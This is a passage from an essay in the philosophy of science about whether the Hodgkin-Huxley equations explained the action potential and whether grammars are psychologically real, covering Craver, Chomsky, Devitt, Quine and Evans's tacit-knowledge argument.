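The equation, the toxin experiment and the X-ray structures all point to four gating particles, but the equation is by far the weakest evidence because its best-fitting exponent varies between experiments. In 1960 Kenneth Cole and John Moore held squid fibres at a very negative voltage before raising it, and the delay before the potassium current rose became so long that they needed the 25th power of n to fit it. A potassium channel does not have 25 gating particles. Each sensor passes through several intermediate positions, which lengthen the delay much as extra particles would.

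Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls the later match between the equations and the channels "merely fortuitous". This seems fair for the number four, but it is less fair to the broader idea that several charged parts must move before ions can cross, because the delay and the steep dependence on voltage were both reasons to take that idea seriously.

### Where the literal reading fails

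In Hodgkin and Huxley's illustration, negatively charged particles move from the outside of the membrane to the inside. The real sensors carry positive charge and move outwards. The two movements have the same electrical effect, so no one could have distinguished them from voltage-clamp records. The potassium channel's pore also opens only after the sensors have moved and the channel's parts have then made a final movement together, not simply when four independent parts are in place.

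The sodium channel has four sensors, while m³ suggests three. This mismatch is less serious than it looks, because the fourth sensor moves more slowly than the others and matters mainly for inactivation, the process that shuts off the sodium current. The mismatch with h is more serious. In the equations, h depends on voltage but not on m. Taken literally, this describes a separate charged particle that responds to voltage independently and can block the path whether or not the activating particles have moved.

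Armstrong, Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas tested inactivation in 1973 by putting pronase, a mixture of enzymes that cut up proteins, inside the fibre. The sodium conductance still rose normally but no longer fell. The blocking part must therefore be within reach of enzymes inside the cell, and activation does not need it. This fits the idea of a separate blocking particle. But later experiments showed that the blocking part itself barely responds to voltage. It is a loop of the channel protein that binds readily only after the voltage sensors have moved, so inactivation depends on voltage mostly through activation. Armstrong and Bezanilla pictured it as a ball on a chain that plugs the pore. More recent structures show the loop wedged beside the pore, squeezing the pore shut.

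Hodgkin and Huxley had considered a mechanism in which inactivation depends on activation. They suggested that the activating particles might change chemically after moving into position. They set this option aside because separate variables were simpler to use.

Single-channel recordings revealed a further problem with the equations, in which sodium channels open quickly and inactivate slowly. In 1983 Richard Aldrich, David Corey and Charles Stevens reported that many sodium channels in mammalian cells open late and then inactivate quickly. The total current still rises fast and declines slowly, because the late openings sustain it. Fast opening with slow inactivation can therefore produce nearly the same curve as slow opening with fast inactivation.

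### Did the equations explain the action potential?

*The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011) introduced Kaplan and Craver's demand for a "model-to-mechanism mapping", which philosophers call 3M. The model's variables must correspond to the components, activities, properties or organisation of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations.

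Craver argued in 2006 that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations did not explain the action potential. He compared them to Ptolemy's system of circles, which predicts where the planets will appear without explaining why they move. He also pointed out that an equation does not show which of its quantities is the cause. One can calculate a pendulum's length from its period or its period from its length, but only the length is a cause. He quoted the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who observed that lookup tables could have replaced the formulas for the conductances.

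Craver thinks Hodgkin and Huxley had part of an explanation, since they knew that ions carry the current and that the membrane's permeability changes. He calls this knowledge a mechanism sketch, an incomplete description with a gap where the cause of the permeability changes should be. In his view, the action potential was properly explained only once biologists had filled the gap with channels. The physiologist Bertil Hille remembers that between 1965 and 1973 prominent scientists still stood up at meetings and asked anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it implied nothing about mechanism.

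Craver wants the mechanism for a practical reason. Scientists who know it can tell when a regularity will break down and how to change it. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, stops action potentials by blocking sodium channels, which the equations give no reason to expect.

Levy thinks that Craver mistakes an abstraction for a gap. On his reading, the model shows how many tiny gates produce the behaviour of a whole fibre. To do this, it needs to assume only that each gate is either open or closed, that its chance of being open depends on the voltage, and that the gates act independently. The equations then describe the total number of open gates. Suppose a membrane has 1,000 potassium gates and n is 0.5. On average 62.5 are open, and the number typically varies by about 8. With a million gates the average is 62,500 and the typical variation about 240, or 0.4 per cent. So a smooth equation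 can describe a fibre whose gates open at random, and the shape of a gate makes no difference to the calculation.

Levy therefore thinks the model needed confirmation that such gates exist, which single-channel recordings provided, but not the later studies of their structure. He also points out that Hodgkin and Huxley wrote, just after their warning, that they considered it established that fairly simple changes in permeability are "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena their equations had reproduced.

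In 1952, only some parts of the model were known to meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement. The voltage, the two currents and the two conductances corresponded to things that experimenters could measure or change. For instance, removing sodium from the sea water affected the current as the equations require. The variables n, m and h did not correspond to anything known. So the equations explained why the voltage rises and falls, given how the conductances change, but not why the conductances change that way.

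Mauk's remark about lookup tables supports this division. If we replace n⁴ and m³h with a table of measured conductances, we can still calculate the pulse. We can also still explain it by sodium entering and potassium leaving, because that explanation never depended on the gating particles. So Levy is right about the action potential and Craver about n, m and h. But Levy goes a little too far in crediting the 1952 model with an account of how separate gates add up. Hodgkin and Huxley had only indirect evidence for gates, and the same equations could have described a membrane that became permeable evenly all over.

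Lauren Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, objects to Kaplan and Craver on different grounds. Nerve cells with different sets of channels can begin firing in the same way. Explaining this similarity requires a model of what the cells have in common, and the details of each cell's channels would not help.

### Models in psychology

Hodgkin and Huxley's critics and defenders agree that there was something in the membrane to find. Weiskopf, who thinks the mapping requirement is too strict for psychology, discusses models for which there may be no matching parts to find. One is ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories. It stores the examples a person has seen and compares each new object with all of them, giving more weight to properties that have proved useful. If colour has been a better guide than size, a difference in colour counts for more. The model predicts which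 objects people will confuse and how their mistakes change as they learn.

Another of Weiskopf's examples is JIM, a model that recognises objects by analysing them into simple solid shapes such as bricks and cylinders. It keeps the features of each shape together with special links that carry signals instantly. No brain has such links, and the modellers included them to make the rest of the model work. Weiskopf still counts these models as explanations because they can meet the usual standards, including being usable to work out what would happen if conditions were different.

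Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that analyses of this kind are sketches of mechanisms. Weiskopf's *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) presents their view as a proposal for uniting psychology with neuroscience. On this view, psychologists say what jobs the system does, and neuroscientists identify the structures that do them. Piccinini and Craver hold that if no structures do these jobs, the analysis has not described how the system works.

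The history of the sodium channel shows that filling in a sketch may also mean revising it. Biologists found sensors and a blocking loop whose actions depend on one another, rather than one part for m and an independent part for h. This is a problem for anyone who assumes that each variable in a successful psychological model will eventually be matched to its own structure. It is less of a problem for Piccinini and Craver, provided they say in advance which findings would show that a sketch was wrong. Otherwise, any later discovery could count as filling in the sketch, and we would claim very little by calling a model a sketch of a mechanism.

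In *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Povich uses brain scans to argue that ALCOVE, JIM and a third model, SUSTAIN, are sketches. SUSTAIN groups similar examples together and starts a new group when an example is surprising. In such brain-scan studies, researchers fit a model to a person's choices, calculate one of its variables on every trial, and look for brain areas whose activity rises and falls with it. A match is evidence that something in the brain varies with the model's variable. But that brain activity may have no part in producing the person's choices, like the idle lamp on the lookup table in the first section. The evidence about channels is stronger because the currents changed when researchers removed inactivation with an enzyme and when they altered the sensors' charges. The comparable test of ALCOVE would be to change the brain activity that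 seems to represent the weight on colour and see whether the person then sorts objects as the model predicts.

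## Whether grammars are in speakers' brains

Speakers follow rules of grammar that most of them could not state. Linguists try to write these rules down, and for a very small part of English four rules are enough:

1. S → NP VP
2. VP → V NP
3. NP → the N
4. NP → the N that VP

S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase. The nouns (N) are "dog", "cat" and "girl", and the verbs (V) are "chased" and "saw". An arrow means that you may replace the symbol on its left with whatever is on its right. To derive a sentence, you start from S and replace symbols until only words remain:

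| Result | Step |
|---|---|
| NP VP | rule 1 |
| the N VP | rule 3 |
| the dog VP | choose a noun |
| the dog V NP | rule 2 |
| the dog chased NP | choose a verb |
| the dog chased the N | rule 3 |
| the dog chased the cat | choose a noun |

The first three rules give 18 sentences, since there are three choices for each noun and two for the verb. The fourth rule makes the number unlimited, because a verb phrase contains a noun phrase, which can now contain another verb phrase, as in "the dog that saw the girl chased the cat".

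The verb phrase is a posit. No sound marks "chased the cat" as a unit or shows that "the dog chased" isn't one. Linguists infer the unit from how speakers use it. For example, in "the dog chased the cat, and the girl did so too", "did so" stands for "chased the cat". It is a further question whether anything in a speaker's brain corresponds to the verb phrase or to rule 2.

### Chomsky and the inside of the sun

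Noam Chomsky, who founded the study of grammars of this kind, distinguished in 1965 between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. The rules of English allow "the boat the sailor the dog bit built sank", in which a dog bit a sailor, the sailor built a boat and the boat sank, but hardly anyone can follow this at first hearing. Chomsky attributes such difficulties to limited memory and still counts the sentence as grammatical. *Generative complexity and psycholinguistics* (Fortis, 2023) recalls the psychologist Judith Greene's warning that linguists could treat convenient data as evidence about language and blame awkward data on performance.

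According to Chomsky, competence is a state of the speaker's mind/brain, and a grammar is a theory of that state. Critics asked how he knew that his rules had "psychological reality". In *Rules and Representations* (1980), he replied by imagining astronomers who can study only the light from the sun's surface. They use it to work out a theory of the nuclear reactions inside, and someone then asks whether those reactions have "physical reality". The astronomers can only repeat their evidence and their theory. More evidence would be welcome, such as a count of the neutrinos that escape from the sun's core, but it would have no special status. Chomsky thought that speakers' judgements about sentences are evidence in the same way as the sunlight, and that linguists who explain them well can claim that their theory is true, as scientists do with any other serious theory.

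This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only laboratory experiments can provide evidence about the mind. But when physicists did count the sun's neutrinos, from the late 1960s, they found only about a third of the number they expected. They took three decades to establish that many of the neutrinos change type on the way to Earth and that the detector had missed them. The theory of the sun survived, but the new evidence changed physics. A new kind of evidence can therefore be worth having even when a theory already explains the old evidence.

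The astronomers' theory also describes a process inside the sun, the fusion of light nuclei into heavier ones, whereas a grammar does not describe what happens inside a speaker. Chomsky insisted that a derivation like the one above does not describe the steps by which anyone produces or understands a sentence. So it is less clear what would have to happen in a brain for the grammar to be true of it.

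### Counting transformations

Psychologists in the 1960s tried a simple answer, which was that the rules of the grammar are steps in understanding. Chomsky's early grammars made this testable because they contained transformations, rules that turn one whole sentence structure into another. The passive transformation is roughly

NP₁ V-ed NP₂ → NP₂ was V-ed by NP₁

and it turns "Morris solved the problem" into "The problem was solved by Morris". Other transformations form negatives and questions. "Wasn't the problem solved by Morris?" therefore takes three transformations, and the plain active sentence takes none.

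George Miller and Chomsky suggested in 1963 that a transformational model of the speaker would be more plausible if people's performance depended on the number and complexity of the transformations in a sentence. The idea became known as the derivational theory of complexity. If listeners recover the basic structure by undoing the transformations one at a time, each extra transformation should require more time or memory.

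The first results were encouraging. Miller and Kathryn McKean (1964) timed people as they converted sentences from one form to another. Changing a sentence to a negative passive took about as long as the sum of the times for making it negative and making it passive.

Harris Savin and Ellen Perchonock (1965) measured memory instead. Their participants heard a sentence followed by eight unrelated words, then repeated the sentence exactly and recalled as many of the words as they could. They reasoned that a sentence that takes up more memory leaves less room for the words. People recalled about 5.3 words after a simple active sentence, 4.6 after a passive and 4.4 after a negative. If these reductions of 0.7 and 0.9 words add together, people should recall about 3.7 words after a negative passive, and they actually recalled about 3.5.

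Dan Slobin's 1966 experiment had more mixed results. He asked people whether a sentence matched a picture. They took longer with passives such as "the boy was hit by the girl", where either child could have hit the other, than with actives. But they were as quick with "the flowers are being watered by the girl" as with its active form. Because flowers can't water girls, people could apparently work out who did what without undoing the passive.

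Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett found in 1967 that a sentence with more transformations could be easier to understand than one with fewer. "The first shot the tired soldier the mosquito bit fired missed" is easier to follow than the same sentence without "first" and "tired", though the grammar of the time required extra transformations for each adjective. For example, it derived "the red house" from "the house which is red", but people don't find the shorter phrase harder to understand.

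Fodor, Thomas Bever and Garrett reviewed the evidence in 1974 and concluded that the theory was probably false, but they did not reject everything in the grammar. In an earlier experiment by Fodor and Bever, listeners who heard a click in the middle of a phrase tended to report it nearer to the boundary between phrases. Such results suggested that listeners group words much as the grammar does, even if they do not perform its transformations.

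Part of the difficulty was that the grammar kept changing. In Chomsky's 1957 theory, forming a negative required a transformation, but in his 1965 theory the negation was already present in the basic structure. Critics also pointed out that "Morris didn't solve the problem" needs an extra rule to supply "did", so Miller and McKean had miscounted. Under the newer theory, their count could be defended again. Fortis thinks that Chomsky's later arguments about psychological reality make most sense as a defence of the independence of linguistics, because they let linguists claim truths about the mind without subjecting those claims to psychologists' tests. Even if Fortis is right, that does not show that the arguments are wrong.

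### Keeping the grammar and changing the link

Duhem, who never accepted atoms, had also argued that an experiment tests a theory only together with other assumptions. Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg made this kind of reply to Fodor, Bever and Garrett in the early 1980s. Pereplyotchik (2017), in *Psychosyntax*, lists the four claims that they found to be jointly inconsistent:

1. The mind uses the correct grammar directly when it processes sentences.
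2. The correct grammar is Chomsky's transformational one.
3. People process active and passive sentences equally fast.
4. Processing time is an accurate measure of how complex the processing is.

Fodor, Bever and Garrett gave up the first claim, and the linguist Joan Bresnan gave up the second. In her grammar the active and passive forms of a verb are separate entries in a mental dictionary, and looking up one takes no longer than looking up the other. Kenneth Forster and Ilmar Olbrei denied the third claim, because in their experiments people read passives more slowly than actives, even when the passives could not sensibly be reversed. They thought Slobin's task mainly measured how people compare sentences with pictures.

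Berwick and Weinberg questioned the fourth claim. The prediction assumes that the listener works out the surface form of the whole sentence before its basic structure. They described a parser (a system that works out the structure of incoming sentences) that does both at once. With this parser, a passive involves more computation but takes no more time.

They also proposed a looser link between grammar and parser. A listener might use a different grammar whose results are easy to convert into those of the correct one. Berwick and Weinberg call this a covering grammar. We can make one for the dog and the cat by removing the verb phrase:

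1. S → NP V NP
2. NP → the N
3. NP → the N that V NP

These rules produce the same sentences as the original four. A listener who uses them never treats "chased the cat" as a unit, though anyone can add the verb phrase afterwards by bracketing each verb with the noun phrase that follows it. W. V. Quine asked what could make it true that a speaker follows one of two such grammars rather than the other, and Gareth Evans answered that it depends on what causes the speaker's abilities.

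Berwick and Weinberg regarded the covered grammar as psychologically real because it gives the best description of the language. Pereplyotchik objects that it does nothing in the listener, and he seems to be right. In our example, the original rule for verb phrases has no effect on what the listener does, so defending the grammar this way means giving up the claim that made it interesting. Mark Steedman added that a child who learns one new rule would often have to rebuild the whole covering grammar, and it is hard to see why evolution would produce two grammars and a translation between them.

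The transformational parsers that programmers built failed for different reasons. Some transformations delete words, so a program that runs them backwards may be unable to tell which words are missing or where they were. The programs also had to search an enormous number of possibilities. By the late 1970s many researchers had given up on such parsers, although the psychological experiments had not refuted transformational grammar.

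### Devitt's bees

All these attempts assume that a grammar is about the mind, and the disagreement is over how. The philosopher Michael Devitt rejects the assumption. He argues in Barber's collection *Epistemology of Language* (2003) that a grammar is a theory of sentences, meaning the sounds and marks that speakers produce. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A theory of what a system produces is different from a theory of its ability to produce it. Someone can study horseshoes without studying blacksmiths.
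2. Rules that describe the products (structure rules) may therefore differ from the rules by which the system makes them (processing rules).
3. A system "respects" structure rules if, mistakes aside, its products conform to them. It can do this without containing the rules.
4. Sentences are products of speakers' competence, and a grammar states their structure rules.
5. So if a grammar is true, it follows that something in speakers respects its rules, but not that the rules are in speakers' heads.

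Devitt's favourite example is the honeybee. A bee that has found food returns to the hive and dances on the vertical honeycomb. Karl von Frisch discovered that the angle between the dance and the vertical equals the angle between the food and the point on the horizon below the sun. If the food is 40 degrees to the right of that point, the bee runs 40 degrees to the right of straight up. This rule describes the dance very well but does not explain how the bee dances at that angle, which Devitt says is still a mystery. The bee may be unable to represent the horizon or an angle at all.

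Devitt uses the term "minimal claim" for the argument's conclusion, which is that "something-we-know-not-what" in a speaker respects the rules of the language. The lookup table for addition likewise respects the rule for carrying, although it never carries a digit. A psychologist needs separate evidence about processing to show anything stronger than the minimal claim.

Devitt agrees with Chomsky that linguists should take their theories to be true, so he is not an instrumentalist. He believes that noun phrases and verb phrases exist, but he locates them outside the head. He also thinks that linguists have to study the products first, because nobody could investigate how bees manage their dance before knowing what the dance means.

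The philosopher Jerrold Katz separated grammars from the brain even more sharply, holding that sentences are abstract objects like numbers, outside space and time. One of his reasons was that a language contains infinitely many sentences, while people will only ever utter a finite number. Devitt answers that talk of infinitely many sentences is a convenient way of stating a law about any sentence that somebody might produce. This seems a sufficient reply to that argument, since we can say that a calculator could add indefinitely many pairs of numbers without supposing that the sums it never performs exist somewhere.

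### What are linguists explaining?

The philosopher John Collins directs his reply at step 4. In *Invariance as the Mark of the Psychological Reality of Language*, he argues that a theory is about whatever stays constant across its explanations and is essential to them. In linguistics this is the speaker's state of mind. Consider two sentences:

- He thinks that Fred is clever.
- His mother thinks that Fred is clever.

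In "His mother thinks that Fred is clever", "his" can refer to Fred, but in "He thinks that Fred is clever", "he" cannot. Linguists explain this by a relation called c-command. A phrase c-commands the phrase it directly combines with and everything inside that phrase, and a pronoun cannot refer to the same person as a name it c-commands. "He" combines with "thinks that Fred is clever", so it c-commands "Fred" and cannot refer to him. "His" combines only with "mother", so it does not c-command "Fred" and can refer to him.

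This explains how people understand the sentences. It does not rely on any property of the sound waves, and it applies equally to speech and print. Linguists also posit silent elements, such as a subject of "leave" in "Fred wants to leave". Collins doubts that such an element could be a property of anything outside the speaker.

Devitt (2013), in *The “Linguistic Conception” of Grammars*, compares syntactic properties with the property of being a vote. A raised hand, a cross on paper and a spoken "aye" have little in common physically, but each can be a vote by convention. The sounds of "cat" are likewise a noun by convention. The comparison works well for nouns, but it is harder to see how there could be a convention about a silent subject that most speakers have never noticed. Collins's argument is more convincing here, although his position is less plausible if he means that sentences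 outside the head have no grammatical properties at all.

The philosopher Georges Rey accepts something close to that conclusion. He believes that speakers hardly ever produce the words and sentences they think they produce. On his view, communication is a *folie à deux*, a harmless illusion that speaker and hearer share. He compares it to the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs make people see a triangle that nobody has drawn. The physical sounds are real, but they only prompt listeners to hear words. Much of his case rests on the complicated relation between sounds and phonemes, the basic sound units of a language.

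Devitt replies that even if phonemes are illusions, nouns may not be. Written letters, for instance, are plainly real. He also asks why two people's illusions should match so reliably that the hearer understands what the speaker meant. Rey thinks that people can have conventions about things that do not exist. Collins points out that we may have an illusion of hearing words but not of hearing silent subjects, which linguists posit to explain the judgements.

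Devitt's and Collins's views about the brain are closer than they sound. Collins thinks a grammar abstractly describes a standing state that speakers draw on when they talk, listen or judge sentences, rather than the steps of processing. He even says that for a grammar to be psychologically real, it is enough that the inside of the speaker respects its rules. But then the claim that the grammar is true of the brain is also weak, and a brain that used the covering grammar might satisfy it.

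### Rules that nobody wrote down

Pereplyotchik thinks that the brain embodies the rules of grammar, which requires more than conforming to them but less than representing them. A mechanical calculator embodies the rules of arithmetic in this way. Its gears are shaped so that it does what the rules require, but the rules are not written anywhere inside it.

Suppose two listeners use rule 3, NP → the N. The first has a list of rules in memory. When he hears "the", he finds rule 3 on the list and learns that a noun must come next. The second has no list, but "the" puts part of his brain into a state that only a noun will complete. He embodies the rule without representing it. Both differ from a listener who merely respects rule 3, because in both a particular internal cause does what the rule requires.

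In his introduction to *Psychosyntax*, Pereplyotchik agrees with Devitt that a grammar is a theory of a public language and that its success does not by itself show anything about minds. He departs from Devitt in thinking that experiments show that listeners build representations of sentence structure, and that they could not do so without embodying or representing some grammar.

One of his examples is "The horse raced past the barn fell". Readers stumble at "fell" because they have taken "raced" as the main verb, and they have to reinterpret it as "that was raced". Another is the difference between these two sentences:

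- The reporter who attacked the senator admitted the error.
- The reporter who the senator attacked admitted the error.

The two sentences contain the same words, but people read the second more slowly and answer questions about it less accurately. John Hale has built parsers that combine grammatical rules with the frequency of each structure, and they have difficulty at the same points as people. The claim that speakers conform to the rules does not, by itself, predict which words will cause difficulty.

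Brain damage is closer to an intervention. Some people with language difficulties after a stroke understand sentences of the first type well but cannot reliably answer questions about the second. However, the second type is harder for everyone, so the stroke may have reduced these people's memory or attention rather than removed a grammatical rule.

Pereplyotchik prefers embodied rules to represented ones because the embodied-rule hypothesis assumes less and, in his view, explains the existing data equally well. He admits that better evidence could change this preference. His argument is convincing against a purely minimal claim, but it does not identify which grammar speakers use, because the rules a parser needs to work out structure may differ from those linguists would choose for a compact description of the language.

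### Rhythms in the brain

*Cortical Tracking of Hierarchical Linguistic Structures in Connected Speech* (2016), by Nai Ding, Lucia Melloni, David Poeppel and colleagues, reported a direct search for phrases in the brain. Chinese speakers heard a steady stream of four syllables a second. Every four syllables made a sentence, with a two-syllable noun phrase and a two-syllable verb phrase, so phrases came twice a second and sentences once. A computer had produced each syllable separately, so no pauses or changes of pitch marked the boundaries.

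Ding and his colleagues measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. In Chinese speakers the activity had rhythms at all three rates, but in English speakers who knew no Chinese it had only the syllable rhythm. The slower rhythms therefore could not come from the sound and must depend on knowing the language. They remained in further experiments in which the researchers controlled how predictable each word was.

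Stefan Frank and Jinbiao Yang (2018) showed that knowing the words might be enough to produce the peaks at the phrase and sentence rates. They used a computer model that represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text, and does not combine words into phrases. When they put the numbers for the experiment's words in sequence, the resulting signal also had peaks at those rates.

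An English sentence of the same kind, "dry fur rubs skin", shows how this can happen. Its words are an adjective, a noun, a verb and a noun. In a stream of such sentences, a noun comes every two words and a verb every four. A brain that responded differently to nouns and verbs would therefore produce both slow rhythms, even if it never grouped "rubs" with "skin".

Amelia Burroughs, Nina Kazanina and Conor Houghton tested the two explanations against each other in 2021. They played listeners a stream of two-word phrases, such as "cold food loud room", and another in which adjectives alternated with verbs, such as "rough give ill tell". Word classes alternate equally regularly in both streams, but only the first contains phrases. The two-word rhythm appeared in listeners' brain activity only for the first stream. A regular alternation of word classes is therefore not enough to produce the rhythm,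 which is a serious problem for Frank and Yang's explanation in its simple form.

The rhythm may still not be specific to grammar. In 2020 Peiqing Jin, Yuhan Lu and Ding asked listeners to group words into pairs with similar meanings in one task and dissimilar meanings in another. The brain rhythm followed the pairs that the task required. It apparently reflects grouping, whether or not a rule of grammar determines the groups. Ding suggested in 2025 that this activity may mark an item's position within its group.

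In a 2025 study, *Decoding Words during Sentence Production with ECoG*, Adam Morgan and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the brains of ten patients. The patients first named pictures, which let the researchers learn the pattern of activity for each of six words, and then described scenes in sentences. In the area that controls speech movements, the patterns appeared in the order in which the patients said the words. In parts of the frontal lobe, the order and timing of the patterns depended on the structure of the sentence, and differed between actives and passives. Subjects and objects also tended to involve different places. This is better evidence for grammatical roles than a rhythm in brain activity is, because it concerns particular words, but it does not show that speakers make a passive by transforming an active.

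In *Active Use of Latent Tree-Structured Sentence Representation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Wei Liu, Ming Xiang and Ding report a behavioural experiment. They showed 372 people one example of a sentence with some words deleted and asked them to shorten a new sentence in the same way. The participants tended to delete complete phrases, as did several language models, and the researchers could reconstruct much of the sentence's structure from the deletions. A test like this could count against our covering grammar, in which "chased the cat" is no more of a unit than "the dog chased". If people readily delete "chased the cat" but not "the dog chased", they are using a grouping that the covering grammar lacks.

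None of these experiments alters the brain's response to a phrase to see whether the listener then understands the sentence differently. The activity they record could therefore track phrases without contributing to comprehension, just as the lamp on the lookup table was a reliable sign of the carry. Stroke damage does change what people understand, but it is far too coarse to remove a single rule.

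### Units that do not match

In *Defining the Relation between Linguistics and Neuroscience* (2005), Poeppel and the linguist David Embick argued that two problems would remain even with better recordings. First, linguists distinguish many separate operations, while neuroscientists often ask where "syntax" is, as if it were one thing. Second, nobody knows how the basic units of linguistics, such as syllables, noun phrases and the operations that combine them, relate to the neurons, groups of neurons and rhythms that neuroscientists study.

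The search for grammar's location in the brain illustrates the first problem. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues reported in 2020 that they found no part of the brain's language network that responds to sentence structure but not to word meanings. This counts against grammar only if each posit must have its own distinct part. The brain may use the same tissue for structure and meaning, just as the calculator with one register carried without a separate part for the carry.

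The units of a grammar are harder to match to the brain than those of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations were to the nerve cell. Their equations contained voltage and current, which physiologists could measure in the membrane, so biologists knew roughly what a gate had to do and where to look for it. A grammar contains no quantity that we can measure in a brain. Chomsky regards this as normal, since scientists have often described something abstractly before anyone found the mechanism. Chemists did so with atoms, but they could connect their theory to weights and volumes they measured in the laboratory.

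Poeppel and Embick propose that linguists break their rules down into operations small enough for a group of neurons to perform, such as joining two items into one or putting items in order, and that neuroscientists then look for circuits that perform them. For rule 2, neuroscientists would look for a circuit that joins a verb to a noun phrase and passes on the result as a single item. That is a more definite target than "syntax", and a brain that used the covering grammar would not contain such a circuit.

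## The hundred-sentence language and the choice between equivalent theories

A grammar with a verb phrase and a covering grammar without one can produce exactly the same sentences about a dog, a cat and a girl. Philosophers call such grammars extensionally equivalent. Anything a speaker says that fits one also fits the other, so it is hard to see what could make one of them the speaker's own grammar. Quine (1970) raised this as a problem for Chomsky in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*.

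Quine imagined two extensionally equivalent grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a more streamlined one. Boys in one Danish school learn English from the first, boys in another school learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars "fit" what every boy says, meaning that both describe it correctly, but each "guides" only the boys who learned from it. A rule guides someone, in Quine's sense, only if he knows it, can state it, and speaks as he does because of it. Neither grammar guides native speakers of English, though both fit what they say.

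Chomsky's theory needs something between fitting and guiding. Native speakers can't state their rules, yet one set is supposed to be theirs and an equivalent set is not. Quine didn't rule this out, but he wanted to know what would count as evidence for it. Judgements about which strings of words are sentences can't decide between equivalent grammars, because these allow exactly the same strings. One grammar might divide "the dog chased the cat" into "the dog" and "chased the cat", and the other into "the dog chased" and "the cat". Quine thought it was no use asking speakers which division is right, because we don't yet understand the question ourselves. He suggested that the answer might depend on which transformations or inferences speakers are disposed to accept.

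In *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, Johnson and Lepore find two questions in Quine's challenge. One is how there could be evidence for one grammar over an equivalent one, and the other is whether there is any. The first is easier to answer. People don't write down a particular grammar whenever someone hypnotises them, but if they did, that would be evidence for it.

### Two theories of a very small language

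Gareth Evans's answer, in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), uses a language with ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". A sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are 100 sentences. "Fa" means that John is bald, "Ga" that John is happy, and "Fb" that Harry is bald.

One theory of the language, the list theory, has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. Three of them are:

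- "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.
- "Ga" is true if and only if John is happy.
- "Fb" is true if and only if Harry is bald.

The other theory, the word theory, has only 21 axioms. There are ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one rule of combination, as in these examples:

- "a" refers to John.
- "F" applies to bald things.
- A predicate followed by a name is true if and only if the predicate applies to whatever the name refers to.

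By the rule of combination, "Fa" is true if and only if "F" applies to whatever "a" refers to. Since "a" refers to John and "F" applies to bald things, "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The same reasoning gives all 100 items on the list, so no judgement about what a sentence means can favour one theory over the other.

Evans thought that evidence about how speakers learn and lose the language could distinguish between the word theory and the list theory. Suppose a learner has heard all ten sentences that contain "a", and then "F" with each of the other nine names. These 19 sentences contain all 20 words. If she has worked out what each word means, as the word theory suggests, she should understand the other 81 sentences the first time she hears them. The list theory gives no reason to expect this. Similarly, adding an eleventh name, "k", adds ten sentences to the language. A learner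 who finds out from "Fk" whom the name refers to will understand the other nine, but someone who learns the language as a list must learn each of the ten separately.

Suppose an injury damages whatever enables a speaker to understand "a". On the word theory, he loses all ten sentences containing "a" at once. On the list theory, each sentence depends on its own state, so damage to one state removes one sentence. An injury could still damage ten of those states, but it would be strange if all ten sentences contained the same word. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from 100, and only 20 of them give ten sentences that share a word, so the chance of this happening at random is about one in 870 billion. As with Perrin's values for Avogadro's number, a common cause explains the pattern much better than coincidence does.

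Evans mentioned a third kind of evidence, how people perceive the structure of a sentence. He also thought an account of the nervous system would settle the matter. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, replies that neuroscientists would have to use the evidence about learning and loss to decide which account of the nervous system to accept. This seems right, at least until they can identify the relevant states without that evidence.

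### What the speaker has to have

Evans said that speakers "tacitly know" the axioms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains that philosophers use this term for knowledge that people can rarely put into words and that is largely or entirely unconscious. On Evans's definition, a speaker tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if he has a disposition such that, whenever he hears "a" with a predicate and tacitly knows what the predicate applies to, he judges the sentence true if and only if the predicate is true of John. Similarly, he tacitly knows that "F" applies to bald people if he has a disposition such that, whenever he hears "F" with a name and tacitly knows whom the name refers to, he judges the sentence true if and only if that person is bald.

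The two theories predict the same judgements, so listing the judgements a speaker is disposed to make would not distinguish them. Evans therefore used "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense, meaning an underlying state that causes the behaviour. The list theory implies that a speaker has 100 such states, while the word theory, according to Evans, implies that he has 20. Under the word theory, two states help cause his response to any given sentence, and each state helps cause his responses to ten sentences.

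Evans did not think that these states were beliefs. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can use that belief in many ways, such as warning her family, poisoning an enemy, or taking small doses to build up resistance. A rat that has been ill after eating a food can only avoid it, though we might say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. Tacit knowledge of what "a" refers to is more like the rat's state, because it only helps the speaker understand and produce sentences that contain "a".

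Stephen Stich made a related point in 1978, which Johnson and Lepore illustrate with this example. Suppose you tacitly "believe" that certain noun phrases obey rule R, and a wealthy linguist promises you a million dollars if they do. You will not conclude that you are about to be rich, because your tacit "belief" doesn't combine with your other beliefs. Weiss (2004), in *Knowledge of Meaning*, disagrees with Evans and argues that speakers' knowledge of word meanings is a genuine attitude, even if they cannot express it. But we can ask whether the 20 states exist without settling whether they are beliefs.

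### The mirror constraint and the missing 5 per cent

The philosopher Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a general requirement, which he called the mirror constraint. If a theory uses the same axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, a single state must help cause the speaker's understanding of all of them. The word theory uses the axiom for "a" in ten derivations, so if that theory is true of a speaker, a single state must contribute to his understanding of those ten sentences.

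The word theory uses its rule of combination in all 100 derivations, so the speaker also needs a state that contributes to all 100. Evans had left this out. His theory has 21 axioms, but he asked for only 20 states. This corresponds better to a third theory, which keeps the ten axioms for names but builds the rule of combination into each of the ten predicates:

- "F" followed by a name is true if and only if the person the name refers to is bald.

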